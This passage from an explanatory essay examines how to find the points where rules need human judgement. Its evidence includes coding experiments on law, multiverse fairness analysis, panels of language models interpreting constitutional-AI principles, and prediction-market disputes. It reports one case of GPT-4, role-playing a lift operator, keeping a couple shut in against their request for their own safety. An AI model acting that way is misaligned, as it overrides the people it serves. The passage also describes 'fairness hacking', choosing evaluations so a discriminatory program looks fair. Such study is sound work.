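In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) tested this with three legally trained research assistants from the same Australian project. In the first week, each independently coded four sections of Australia's Copyright Act in Turnip. These sections allow people to use copyrighted work for purposes such as study, parody and news reporting. In the second week, the assistants coded three different sections after a two-hour meeting to agree on the key terms.

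The researchers measured the similarity of two coders' work by dividing the number of items they shared by the average number each had written. If one coder wrote 60 terms, another wrote 40, and 10 were the same, the similarity was 10/50, or 20%. The researchers calculated this before and after removing differences in things like tense and capitalisation.

| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
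|---|---|---|
| **Terms, as submitted** | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| **Terms, after tidying** | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| **Rules, as submitted** | 0% | 1.01% |
| **Rules, after tidying** | 16.85% | 38.72% |

These poor figures for literal translation exaggerate the disagreement because they compare strings of characters, not legal results. "If A or B, then C" counts as different from the pair of rules "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", although they always give the same answer. One coder wrote a single atom for "research or study" where another wrote eight. The two weeks also covered different sections, and three people are too few to generalize from.

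The measure could also exaggerate agreement. If all three coders had written an atom called "dealing.isFair", they would have matched perfectly on it without anyone deciding what makes a use of someone's work fair. Witt and colleagues also found real problems of interpretation, including vague words and ambiguous grammar, and concluded that coders can't resolve all of them in advance.

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) ran a larger American experiment and examined what the finished programs did. They gave fifteen teams a short extract from the US Bankruptcy Code listing debts that bankruptcy doesn't cancel, including debts from fraud, child support and student loans. Bankruptcy can cancel student loans only if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student.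 Each team had up to five hours to build a website that asked people about their debts and told them whether the extract applied.

Every team finished, but thirteen of the fifteen websites handled the three kinds of debt incorrectly. Some gave people who owed child support no information about their student loans. Others implied that a fraudster could escape his debts by enrolling on a course. Having a law student on the team made little difference. Five of the six teams with one got the debts wrong, as did eight of the nine without. These were plain mistakes, because courts agree that each debt needs separate treatment.

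"Undue hardship" is a real judgement step. American courts use two competing standards to decide what it means, and both leave room for discretion. The teams dealt with it in several ways:

- One computer scientist left it out, so the website treated every student loan as impossible to cancel.
- Six teams of computer scientists copied the phrase into a question and left users to decide whether it applied to them.
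- Two teams of computer scientists took a definition from disability law, which has nothing to do with bankruptcy.
- Five teams with a law student made a court's standard stricter so that they could code it. For example, many law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the official poverty line, although judges have cancelled the loans of people above it.
- One team with a law student told users to see a lawyer.

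Only the last team openly passed the question to somebody qualified to answer it. The six that copied the phrase left it to the debtor, who had come to the website for an answer. The other eight teams settled the question themselves, and their users had no way to tell. No team recognised the errors in its website. Of the participants, 15 of the 19 computer scientists but none of the six law students agreed that court clerks could record the website's answers as official decisions.

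The participants were students working for an afternoon, so a tax software company would probably do better. But their programs all ran, so working code doesn't prove that the original text was complete. Australia's "robodebt" system also ran, but it raised hundreds of thousands of mistaken welfare debts because of legal errors in its design, and the government agreed to a settlement worth more than $1.8 billion. The useful product of this test is therefore the programmer's list of unanswered questions, which is lost if the programmer answers them without recording them.

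### Swapping one choice for another

To find out whether a frozen choice matters, such as the three points for each child, the office can keep everything else fixed and change it:

1. Pick one thing that a person supplied, such as a weight, a cut-off, a category or a rating.
2. Before looking at any results, list the alternatives that a reasonable person could defend.
3. Run the procedure again with each alternative.
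4. Record whether the result changes.

If each child counts for w points, the family scores 3w + 2 and the man always scores 10, so the family gets the flat only if w is more than 8/3, about 2.67. An official who presents the family's greater need as a measurement would have to explain why each child should count for more than 2.67 months without a home.

The office can also swap an encoding choice, such as whether to count the family's unborn child. Combining this with three possible weights gives six versions of the procedure. The table shows the family's score and who wins:

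| Points for each child | Unborn child counts | Unborn child doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 8, man | 6, man |
| **3** | 11, family | 8, man |
| **4** | 14, family | 10, coin toss |

If the office awards two points for each child, the man gets the flat whether or not the unborn child counts. If it awards three, the result depends on whether the unborn child counts. An official who tested only the two-point rule would wrongly conclude that the definition of a child didn't matter.

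The test depends on which alternatives count as defensible. Changing an applicant's income could also change the result, but the payslip supports only one figure. For the weight given to a child, somebody has to decide which alternatives are defensible, and an official who wanted a reassuring result could list only 2.9 and 3.1. The test also can't show which weight is right, and a choice that doesn't affect who gets this flat may well determine who gets the next one.

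### Testing every combination

Multiverse analysis is the same test on a larger scale. Steegen and colleagues introduced it to psychology when many of the field's published results were proving hard to reproduce. They proposed listing all the reasonable choices in preparing a dataset, then repeating the analysis for every combination of choices, or "universe". The housing table is a multiverse analysis with six universes.

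In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) applied the method to fairness. They used US census data to train programs that predict whether people on low incomes have public health insurance. They were especially interested in choices that analysts make without considering an alternative, or don't recognise as choices. Their nine design decisions included whether to leave out race, whether to group ages into bands, which type of statistical model to use, and where to put the cut-off. Combining the options gave 61,440 universes.

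The fairness score for each universe measured how differently the program treated racial groups. It was the larger of two gaps between groups, one in the false positive rate and the other in the true positive rate, which is the share of insured people whom the program correctly identifies. A score of 0 means that both rates are equal across groups, and 1 is the worst possible result.

The fairness scores ranged from 0 to 1. Some of the extremes are probably less alarming than they look, because a program that gives everyone the same answer has no gap between groups, and a few people can create a very large gap when a group is very small. But many programs that performed about equally well overall had very different fairness scores.

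How the analyst split the data into training and test sets mattered most, accounting for 37.5% of the variation in fairness. An analyst can split the data at random, or give both sets the same proportion of insured people, of each race, or of both. The cut-off accounted for 8.1% of the variation, and the combination of split and cut-off for another 31.3%. Treating the 10% of people with the lowest scores as uninsured gave the least fair programs when the analyst had balanced the data by insurance status, but the fairest on average when the analyst had split it any other way. Leaving out race or sex, which a critic might have checked first, did not on its own have one of the ten largest effects.

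The researchers repeated the whole analysis five times with different random numbers and got very similar results. A random 1% of the universes, about 614, was enough to identify the most important decisions, though not to rank the minor ones reliably. An organisation with a small budget could still use the method.

In another part of the study, Simson and colleagues kept each program unchanged and varied only how they evaluated it. They compared white people with everyone else or compared every race separately, included or excluded certain racial groups, and tested the program on everyone or on a subset such as residents of Los Angeles. These choices gave 28 ways to score the same program. For 94.5% of the programs, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart. One fairly typical program scored 0.638 under the original method and a perfect 0 under another. A company could therefore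 make a discriminatory program look fair by choosing how to score it, which the researchers call fairness hacking.

Some of these alternatives are not defensible. The researchers strongly discourage excluding racial groups, but included the option because people do it. A regulator who allowed only reasonable evaluations might find a smaller spread. The regulator could also require companies to report every result from those evaluations, so they couldn't choose the most flattering.

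To interpret so many results, researchers often fit a simpler statistical model to them and use it to estimate how much each decision matters. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), which proposes the DECIDE framework for measuring the importance of decisions, warns that these estimates can be wrong if the simpler model misses the real pattern. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds other neutral-looking choices that affect fairness, such as how to fill in missing values. It also points out that components that are fair separately may be unfair in combination, so testing each one alone isn't enough.

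A multiverse contains only the decisions that somebody thought to list. Simson and colleagues varied nine design decisions, but every program predicted the same thing, and the researchers had to choose one main measure of fairness. If the auditors of the American hospital program had varied its cut-off and statistical model while still predicting cost, they could have run thousands of universes without discovering that cost was a poor measure of illness.

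For the housing office, the tests would find these judgements:

| | Design | Encoding | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Renaming** | Misses the three points for each child, unless someone deletes the 3 and tries to recover it | Finds undefined words on the form, but also flags words that everyone applies alike | Finds need(x) if it has no definition |
| **Writing code** | Finds forgotten cases, such as a three-way tie, but accepts any complete formula | Misses the unborn child if the program receives only the number of children | Finds need(x) if the programmer records the question instead of answering it |
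| **Swapping choices** | Finds that the three points decide who gets the flat, if someone lists another weight | Finds that the unborn child matters, if someone tries counting the children both ways | Finds that the clerk's rating matters, if someone substitutes another reasonable rating |

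## Finding judgement steps by comparing those who apply the rule

Renaming, coding and swapping all involve changing the procedure. An office can also leave the text alone and compare the people who apply it:

1. Choose several executors who are competent to apply the rule, which means that they understand its language and know any other rules it refers to.
2. Give them all the same rule and the same cases, and have them work separately.
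3. Record every answer, including "I can't tell".
4. Look for the cases on which they differ.

Suppose a housing rule gives priority to families whose home is "unfit for children", and five officers apply it to two files. All five call a house with no roof unfit, but only three say the same about a damp room. If they all read the file properly, the rule probably doesn't settle whether a damp room is unfit, so the result depends on which officer handles the application. The assistants who coded Australia's copyright law could differ simply by wording the same rule differently. Comparing verdicts avoids that problem, because officers who would explain "unfit" differently can still reach the same answer.

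### Entropy over reasonable interpreters

This test is useful to AI developers because they now write many of their rules in ordinary language. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model judges responses against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and developers use its judgements to train a model. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) show how much such rules can leave open by giving GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The first forbids a robot to injure a human or to allow one to come to harm through inaction. GPT-4 played a lift operator who had heard about a deadly virus and a strict lockdown. When a couple got in and asked for the lobby, it shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. Later it let them out, because keeping them there might do more harm than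 good. Asimov's law doesn't specify how to compare the harm of infection with the harm of being locked in a lift.

To measure this kind of openness, He and colleagues imagine a panel of reasonable interpreters. An interpretation counts as reasonable if it relies on the words of the rule, has some legal or practical support, and doesn't contradict itself. Each interpreter decides whether a given response complies with the rule. If p is the share who think it does, the panel's entropy is

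H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

With five interpreters, a unanimous verdict has an entropy of 0, a 4–1 split has 0.72, and a 3–2 split has 0.97. An even split would have the maximum of 1. Averaging the entropy over many cases gives a score for the rule. Somebody still has to decide which interpretations are reasonable, and an office that accepted only one would always get an entropy of 0.

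The researchers used a panel of five language models released in 2024 or 2025, two from Google, two from Alibaba and one from Meta. The rules were 56 principles that Anthropic had published for its model Claude, reworded as requirements such as "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". The cases came from 5,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot. The panel applied all 56 rules to a sample of 1,000 conversations, and applied the five rules that caused the most disagreement to the full set.

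For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For two of those rules, this happened in over 85% of conversations. One required a response to recognise a right to universal equality and fair treatment, and the other required it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

These figures are high partly because one dissenter in five is enough to count as a split. Suppose a rule is clear, and each model makes a random mistake 13% of the time. The chance that all five agree is 0.87⁵ + 0.13⁵, or about 50%, so the panel would split on half the cases from these mistakes alone. Random mistakes are a much less plausible explanation for the two most divisive rules, since each model would have to make one about 32% of the time to produce a split in 85% of cases. These calculations assume that the models make mistakes independently,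 which is unlikely for models from the same company.

He and colleagues also built a panel from a single model by telling it to interpret the rules in twelve different ways borrowed from legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly. None of the five rules that most divided these twelve interpreters was among the five that had most divided the five models. Two lists of five picked at random from 56 rules would have nothing in common about 61% of the time, so the panels showed no sign of agreeing about which rules were worst. Their complete rankings may have been more alike, but an office that wants to know which of its rules are most open to interpretation should expect the answer to depend on which interpreters it uses.

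### Undecided raters and divided raters

A panel may fail to agree because its members hold opposite views or because none of them can decide. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a score called DELTA that distinguishes the two. Each rater answers two questions about a case, whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it. Let q be 1 if the rater says it is permitted and 0 otherwise, and let q′ be 1 if the rater says it is prohibited and 0 otherwise. The rater's judgement is

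x = (q + 1 − q′) / 2.

Someone who thinks the policy permits the case and doesn't prohibit it scores 1, and someone who thinks the reverse scores 0. Someone who gives the same answer to both questions scores ½. If x̄ is the average over all the raters, their disagreement about the case is

d = 4x̄(1 − x̄).

The formula is based on the chance that two verdicts drawn at random conflict, which is 2x̄(1 − x̄) if x̄ is the chance of a favourable verdict. This chance is at most ½, so the formula doubles it to give a scale from 0 to 1. A policy's DELTA score is the average of d over all cases.

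With n raters, d splits exactly into two parts:

d = (4/n) Σ xₖ(1 − xₖ) + 4s².

Here xₖ is the judgement of rater k, and s² is the variance of the judgements, which measures how spread out they are. The first part is indecision within raters, and the second is disagreement between them. Two panels of ten show the difference:

| Panel | x̄ | Within raters | Between raters | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
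| **Eight firmly say "permits", two firmly say "prohibits"** | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| **All ten are undecided** | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first panel, every xₖ is 0 or 1, so xₖ(1 − xₖ) is always 0. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and four times that is 0.64. In the second panel, every xₖ is ½, so xₖ(1 − xₖ) is always ¼, and four times the average is 1. The variance is 0 because the raters all gave the same judgement.

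A manager might respond differently to the two panels. If ten officers can't decide whether a damp room is unfit, they may need a doctor's report or a definition. If eight are sure it is and two are sure it isn't, they already have definitions, and the manager has to choose between them.

The word "undecided" is slightly misleading, though. Dong and colleagues give the example of a student who uses AI to quiz herself on the course when school policy says students cannot use AI for their homework. The policy neither prohibits this nor explicitly allows it. Ten raters could all be certain of that, answer "no" to both questions, and give the policy the maximum score of 1. A head teacher who has to rule on the case faces a judgement step, but a clearer definition of "homework" wouldn't remove it. It would be better to record "not covered" separately from "can't tell".

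### Testing the score

Recruiting enough people to judge every case is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also calculated DELTA with a language model simulating the raters. To test this substitute, they wrote 20 university policies about speech. Some were platitudes, such as affirming the university's commitment to truth, and others were precise, such as a ban modelled on the American legal test for incitement. For cases, they used 20 real campus controversies, including one about a professor who displayed a flag supporting the police on his office door.

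The human raters were American adults recruited online. Thirty people judged each policy, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents, and each person applied two policies to all 20 cases. The researchers replaced the 7% who failed at least one attention check. The language model then judged the same cases, playing the roles of 30 invented people with different backgrounds and concerns.

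The researchers compared the two rankings of the policies using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.48, which they call moderate. With only 20 policies, the true figure could easily be much higher or lower. The simulated panel still did better than the alternatives. Asking a language model directly how ambiguous each policy was produced a ranking that only weakly resembled the human one, and a score based on how concrete the words were had almost no relation to it.

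A second test used policies that were clearer or less clear than they sounded. The researchers based it on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic and invented two groups of raters who understood some political terms differently. Ten policies used vague language but depended on something that both groups understood the same way. Another ten sounded precise but depended on a term that the groups understood differently. DELTA ranked all ten vague-sounding policies as the least ambiguous, while a language model that rated the texts directly ranked the policies in nearly the opposite order.

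Housing rules can also seem more exact than they are. "The flat goes to the applicant with the most complete months of local connection" sounds more exact than "no one should have to sleep outdoors", but officers may disagree about whether months in the local prison count. Having them apply the rule to a former prisoner would reveal this disagreement, which they could miss by only reading the rule.

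The republic test is limited evidence for DELTA because the researchers designed the invented raters to disagree about the ten precise-sounding policies. It shows that DELTA can detect disagreement already in the panel, but not that a simulated panel would contain the right disagreements. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that someone could probably construct a test that DELTA would fail. They also warn that scores are comparable only within a single set of cases and raters. For example, an office could get a score of 0 for "unfit for children" by testing the phrase only on houses without roofs.

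### Principles that agree, conflict or don't apply

Many AI developers train their models on preference labels, which record which of two responses a person thought was better. The label doesn't include the person's reasons. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, try to find out when a list of principles would have settled the choice. For each pair of responses, they go through the principles one by one and ask which response fits that principle better, if either does. There are three possible results:

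- consensus, where at least one principle favours a response and no principle favours the other;
- conflict, where some principles favour one response and some favour the other;
- indifference, where no principle favours either.

In one example, the possible replies to a patient are "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor". A principle of being helpful favours the aspirin, and a principle of referring people to experts favours the doctor, so the principles conflict. The person labelling the responses has to use judgement when the principles conflict or favour neither reply, but not when they agree.

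The researchers took 21 principles from a project that had asked members of the American public how an AI should behave. They applied them to two sets of labelled response pairs, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, the principles either favoured the same response or favoured neither.

Buyl and colleagues then measured discretion arbitrariness, the share of consensus cases in which a labeller who had a preference chose the response that the principles didn't favour. For the human labels, it was 28.9% on Anthropic's data and 14.4% on Peking University's.

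Principle supremacy measures how often one principle wins when it conflicts with another. Suppose "avoid harm" and "be helpful" favour different responses in 50 pairs, and the labeller picks the less harmful response in 40 of them. "Avoid harm" then has a supremacy of 0.8 over "be helpful", and "be helpful" has a supremacy of 0.2 over "avoid harm". The researchers combined these figures into a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. On Anthropic's data, people gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, cruelty, racism and sexism, and low priority to being helpful, as expected for labels collected to make Anthropic's models less harmful. But no principle won every time, and nobody had written the ranking down for the labellers.

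Nobody had given the labellers these 21 principles either, so "arbitrariness" is a harsh word for disagreeing with them. Anthropic largely left its workers to decide what was harmful. The definition of consensus is also loose, because one principle is enough if the other twenty don't apply. If no principle mentions good writing, a labeller who picks a much better written response over a slightly more polite one counts as arbitrary.

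The researchers used GPT-4o to decide which response fitted each principle and treated it as an oracle, so the measurement itself contains a judgement step. They admit that even deciding whether a response rejects cruelty can require discretion. If GPT-4o misapplied a principle, a person who applied it correctly would look arbitrary.

As a labeller, GPT-4o had an arbitrariness of under 1% on both datasets, but this doesn't show how well it followed the principles, because the researchers compared its choices with its own interpretations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9.3% and 6.9%, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 15.6% and 7.7%. These models may have applied the principles more faithfully than the human labellers, or they may just have resembled GPT-4o more closely. Repeating the study with a different oracle, or with several people in its place, would help distinguish between these explanations. All three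 models date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

### One constitution, several executors

A list of principles also leaves open how to combine them. Suppose a constitution consists of "be accurate", "be brief" and "be polite". Response A is more accurate, while response B is briefer and more polite. A program that counts each principle as one vote chooses B, while one that puts accuracy first chooses A. A language model given the list and both responses will also choose one, but nobody can tell from the list how it weighed the principles.

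Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the choice of executor matters. They had language models propose principles to explain people's preference labels, then kept the principles fixed and changed the executor, using three datasets and six models. A language model that judged the responses directly agreed with a majority vote of the principles on 73% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even two fully mechanical rules, the majority vote and a rule that follows the most reliable principle that applies, agreed with each other on only 83% of pairs.

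The language model also matched the original human labels slightly more often than the majority vote did, by 64.5% to 60.7%. Clifford and colleagues point out that the model can add criteria of its own, in which case some of its success has nothing to do with the constitution. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the model applied the constitution better. One could check this by giving the model the same pairs of responses with no principles. If it still matched 64% of the labels, the constitution would account for very little of its success.

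The study ran the same model twice, a control that the five-model panel needed. Different models that thought a principle applied agreed about 72–73% of the time on which response it favoured, while the same model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. Out of 100 cases, different models would therefore disagree in 27 or 28, and a single model would disagree with itself in 19 or 20. Only about 8 of those 27 or 28 disagreements are due to the models interpreting principles differently. Clifford and colleagues call this a substantial portion, although it is less than a third.

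The other 19 or 20 may still be meaningful. A model may change its answer because the principle doesn't settle the case, just as an undecided officer might say "unfit" on Monday and "fit" on Tuesday. One could test this by rerunning the model on questions with a definite answer, such as which response has more words. If its answers changed equally often there, the cause would be the model rather than the principle.

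### Disputes over real contracts

People in a study lose nothing by disagreeing, so their answers may not show which rules will cause trouble in practice. Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* (2026), by Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal, looks at real disputes on two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. People there bet on future events using contracts with written rules for deciding who has won. According to Mondaq's *It's Not on the House*, one such contract was on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the Super Bowl, and about $57 million of trading depended on it. She appeared briefly in the background of the halftime show without a microphone. Everyone could see what she had done, but the contract's wording left it unclear whether that counted as performing.

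Hall and Paschal collected the rules of 10,000 contracts and had GPT-4.1 grade each from 0 to 3 on ten possible faults, where 3 meant severe ambiguity. They then trained a statistical model to predict from these grades which contracts people would dispute. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the model picked out the disputed one about three times in four. The faults that best predicted disputes were a vaguely defined question, uncertainty about which person or organisation counted, and no named source for settling the result.

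Hall and Paschal's model answered ten specific questions designed for this kind of contract. The language model that Dong and colleagues found to be poor at rating ambiguity just read a policy and gave an overall impression. This difference may explain why the two findings seem to conflict. A grader who knows which faults to look for can probably find many of them without a panel, although somebody has to write a new list of faults for each subject.

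Hall and Paschal caution that some events may be both hard to judge and hard to write rules for, in which case rewriting a contract might not prevent the dispute. GPT-4.1 may also have read about famous disputes during training, so they plan to test the method on contracts that haven't been settled yet. They deliberately included more disputed contracts than a random sample would, so disputes are much more common in their data than in the market as a whole.

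### When disagreement misleads

A trader who has bet that Cardi B won't perform has a financial reason to argue that she didn't, even if the meaning of "perform" is clear. To find out whether the rule is open to interpretation, one can ask people who haven't placed a bet, or ask the trader about a similar contract where the same interpretation would lose them money. If the trader's interpretation changes to suit the bet, their disagreement is weak evidence that the rule is ambiguous.

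Disagreement can also come from incompetent executors, like most of the teams that coded the bankruptcy law. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, a small model, Llama-3 8B, chose against the consensus on 66% of Anthropic's pairs. Choosing at random would have gone against it on only 50%, so the problem was more likely in the model than in the principles. A panel should include some cases that the text clearly settles, and the organiser should be cautious about anyone who often gets these wrong.

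A clearer rule may produce more disagreement if it is harder to follow. Clifford and colleagues rewrote their principles to make them less ambiguous, which raised agreement between the language model and the majority vote from 73% to 78%. But the models agreed slightly less often about whether a principle applied at all. Most of this drop came from the weakest of the six models, probably because the new principles were more complicated.

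If competent people still disagree, the organiser can show them the relevant passage and each other's reasons. A clerk who has written 5 for 68 + 57 will withdraw the answer, but an officer who thinks a cold car is worse than a damp room may understand the opposing reasons and still not change her mind. Dong and colleagues cite Judgment Sieve, a method that gives people more information about a case when they are individually unsure and has them discuss it when they disagree. They also cite research in which people judged whether one sentence followed from another. Many of the disagreements persisted when the researchers collected more answers or supplied more context, which suggests that the sentences had several plausible interpretations.

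Junior officers may give in to a senior one during discussion, so the organiser should ask people who change their minds what persuaded them. If they had missed a line in the file, that is a good reason to think their original answer was a mistake, but a colleague's seniority is not.

Lasting disagreement between honest experts doesn't prove that a question has no fixed answer. Mathematicians might disagree on Knuth's question about nth powers, but they would all accept the same kind of proof, so the question is difficult but has a fixed answer. Two housing officers, however, probably couldn't name any evidence that would settle whether the car is worse than the damp room. Even if there is a right answer, as Dworkin might argue, the procedure depends on whoever applies it until somebody finds that answer in a way the other officers can check.

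### When agreement misleads

In 1863, a Liverpool merchant named Raffles agreed to sell 125 bales of cotton that would arrive from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Hall and Paschal recount that two ships had that name, one leaving Bombay in October and the other in December. The buyers meant the October ship and Raffles meant the December one, so the court decided that the two sides had never really agreed. If Raffles had shown the contract to ten other merchants beforehand, all ten might have said it was clear. They would have noticed the problem only if someone had asked them about a case with two ships.

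A panel therefore needs difficult cases. Dong and colleagues produced them for some of their datasets by giving a language model two similar policies and asking for situations that would comply with one but violate the other. This is a sensible way to find small differences in wording, but it might never produce a case with a second ship named *Peerless*, because nothing in the contract suggests that there is one.

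Shared training can also make a panel agree. He and colleagues looked at conversations in which a narrow interpretation of a rule led to one verdict and a broad interpretation led to the other. Each of the five models favoured the broad interpretation on average, unless told otherwise. If all five give the same verdict on such a case, the entropy is 0, even though the rule can also be interpreted narrowly. Researchers can check for this by telling each model to interpret the rule narrowly and seeing whether its verdict changes. This would help more than adding a sixth model trained on much the same data.

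Ten officers who learned the job from the same manager may all score the same damp room 7 out of 10 for need. Their agreement makes the office predictable, but the number comes from the manager. People also agree about sums because of training, but nearly everyone who reads the rule has learned arithmetic. An applicant reading it at home can't know about the manager's 7. Comparing these officers with officers from another town could show whether the agreement depends on local training, though both groups might share the wider culture's assumptions about families and single men.

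People may also agree because they earn money by doing so. Polymarket settles disputes through a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that voters on the losing side forfeit currency to the winners, so everyone tries to vote for the side they expect to win. Voters usually converge on the correct answer because it is the most obvious one. But if the contract didn't define "perform", they might converge on whichever answer seemed most popular, and a 95% vote wouldn't show that the word had determined the answer. An organiser can avoid this by collecting answers privately and not rewarding people for matching each other.

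A further control needs only a second panel of similar people, and tests whether the rule's text affects the verdicts at all. Suppose ten officers follow the instruction "give the flat to the applicant with the greatest need", and nine choose the family over the man in his car. The organiser then asks ten other officers who should get the flat, without giving them a rule. If nine of them also choose the family, the word "need" has probably added little to the officers' existing views. A third panel could follow the rule "give the flat to whoever has been homeless longest". If all ten choose the man, who has been homeless for ten months to the family's two, this rule, unlike the first, has changed the result.

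## Formalising, declaring or keeping the judgement

Suppose the housing office has compared its officers' judgements and found that the officers disagree about whether a damp room is "unfit for children". The office could define the phrase, ask a named person to rule on each case, tell the officers how to interpret the phrase, or change nothing.

| Response | What it removes | Who now judges | Main cost |
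|---|---|---|---|
| **Define "unfit" as humidity above 70%** | Differences between officers who have the same reading | Whoever chose humidity and 70% | Bad results in cases the definition didn't foresee |
| **Have a surveyor rule on each home** | Doubt about who decided, and why | The surveyor | Time, and reliance on one person's views |
| **Tell officers to read "unfit" narrowly** | Some of the disagreement | Whoever chose the narrow reading, and officers in the remaining cases | Families whom a broader reading would have helped |
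| **Leave it to each officer** | Nothing | Each officer | Results that depend on which officer visits |

### Writing a definition

Once the office has its definition, it can settle the dispute about damp rooms with a meter. But somebody had to decide that a home is unfit only when humidity is above 70%, and a meter can't show whether that threshold is right. The definition excludes a room at 69% even if a baby with asthma lives there.

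Mathematicians make a similar trade when they write out a proof in full. According to the description of a modern edition of Turing's doctoral thesis, if a machine could verify every step, mathematicians would need intuition only for the axioms. They would still have to accept the axioms, but that is much less to examine than a thousand separate steps.

The definition is progress for the same reason. The office decides once instead of hundreds of times, and the decision stays the same from one visit to the next. Applicants can read it, a doctor can argue that the figure should be 60%, and the office can rerun last year's applications to see who would have gained.

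A definition can also start arguments that a vague phrase had postponed. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, point out that people who fully agree on a moral principle tend to disagree about the measures, thresholds and trade-offs needed to put it into an algorithm. One of their examples is software for scheduling school start times in Boston. Its developers tried to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to residents. Residents objected, and the city never adopted the software.

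### Marking the steps that need intuition

Turing tried to separate the mechanical parts of mathematics from the parts that need judgement. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing studied what happens when mathematicians keep adding such statements as new axioms.

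The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998) describes the simplest version, which uses the statement that a system is consistent. A mathematician who trusts a system L will accept that L never leads to a contradiction, although L can't prove this. She adds the statement to L as an axiom and gets a stronger system, L₁. But L₁ can't prove its own consistency either, so she repeats the process to get L₂, L₃ and so on. She can then combine all of these into one system and start again from there.

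To keep track of the stages, the mathematician needs ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, and the next is ω + 1. A machine can produce the axioms for a stage from a formula that names its ordinal. However, no machine can always tell whether a formula names an ordinal, so the mathematician has to judge this herself. In one of the paper's systems, Turing adds an axiom that a formula names an ordinal "whenever we feel certain" that it does.

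Turing wanted a proof to show clearly which steps used intuition and which were purely formal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains that, for Turing, intuition is present throughout a mathematician's thinking. Once she formalises a proof, intuition is explicit at the steps where she recognises a truth that the system can't prove, and these steps resemble declared queries.

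The method worked less well than this suggests. Turing proved that the stages up to ω + 1 are enough to prove every true statement of the important form "every whole number passes this mechanical test". But his proof uses a formula that names an ordinal only if the statement is true. Recognising that the formula names an ordinal is therefore as hard as recognising that the statement is true, so the mathematician has marked the judgement without making it any easier. Welch's *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary* calls the results of Turing's paper equivocal and perhaps somewhat disappointing to him.

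Turing also changed his mind about intuition. In 1939 he assumed that mathematicians could recognise such truths, but by 1947 he was stressing that they make mistakes. A housing office should assume that its surveyor makes mistakes too, and give people a way to correct her.

### A template for a declared query

A declared query needs more than a name. The office could write its query about damp like this:

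| Part of the query | Example |
|---|---|
| **Question** | Is this home unfit for children because of damp? |
| **Who answers** | The surveyor, or her deputy if she knows the family or hasn't replied in five days |
| **What they see** | Humidity readings, photographs and medical letters, without the applicant's name or place on the list |
| **Allowed answers** | "Unfit", "fit", "can't tell" or "the rule doesn't cover this" |
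| **What happens next** | "Unfit" gives priority and "fit" doesn't; "can't tell" leads to a second visit; "doesn't cover this" goes to the housing committee |
| **What the office records** | The answer, the reasons, the evidence, the date and the surveyor's name |
| **Who can appeal** | The applicant, or anyone who loses a flat because of the answer, to a panel without the surveyor |

Several of these parts have equivalents in the law. He et al. note that courts consult records of how lawmakers drafted a statute, follow earlier rulings and review each other's decisions on appeal. They found little of this in constitutional AI. The method doesn't explicitly check whether a principle applies to a conversation, and there is no record of the drafters' intent that could settle a doubtful case.

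The office also has to choose the right person to ask. In cut-and-choose, Maya was the obvious person to say how much she liked chocolate, but nobody can say with the same authority whether someone else's home is fit to live in. A surveyor and a doctor may answer differently because one knows about damp and the other about lungs.

Queries are slow, too. If each visit takes an hour, 200 homes will take the surveyor five weeks. The office could save most of that time by combining a query with a definition. For example, it could treat homes below 60% humidity as fit and those above 80% as unfit, and send the surveyor only to the rest.

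### Asking the people affected

An office can also ask the people a procedure will affect to help design it. Lee and colleagues did this with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that can use it. Somebody has to choose which organisation gets each donation, and sending food where people need it most may mean a longer drive.

Over a year, the researchers worked with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff. Each participant built a computer model of how they thought the charity should choose recipients. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, and a program combines the rankings using the Borda rule. The staff then receive the program's recommendations, with explanations, and make the decision.

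Under the Borda rule, a model choosing among three recipients gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third. Suppose five models rank a shelter, a pantry and a school:

| Models | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three models** | Shelter | Pantry | School |
| **Two models** | Pantry | School | Shelter |

The pantry wins with 7 points to the shelter's 6 and the school's 2. If the charity counted only the models' first choices, the shelter would win by three votes to two. The Borda rule is therefore a frozen choice, like Xannon's decision to average everyone's views about the pie.

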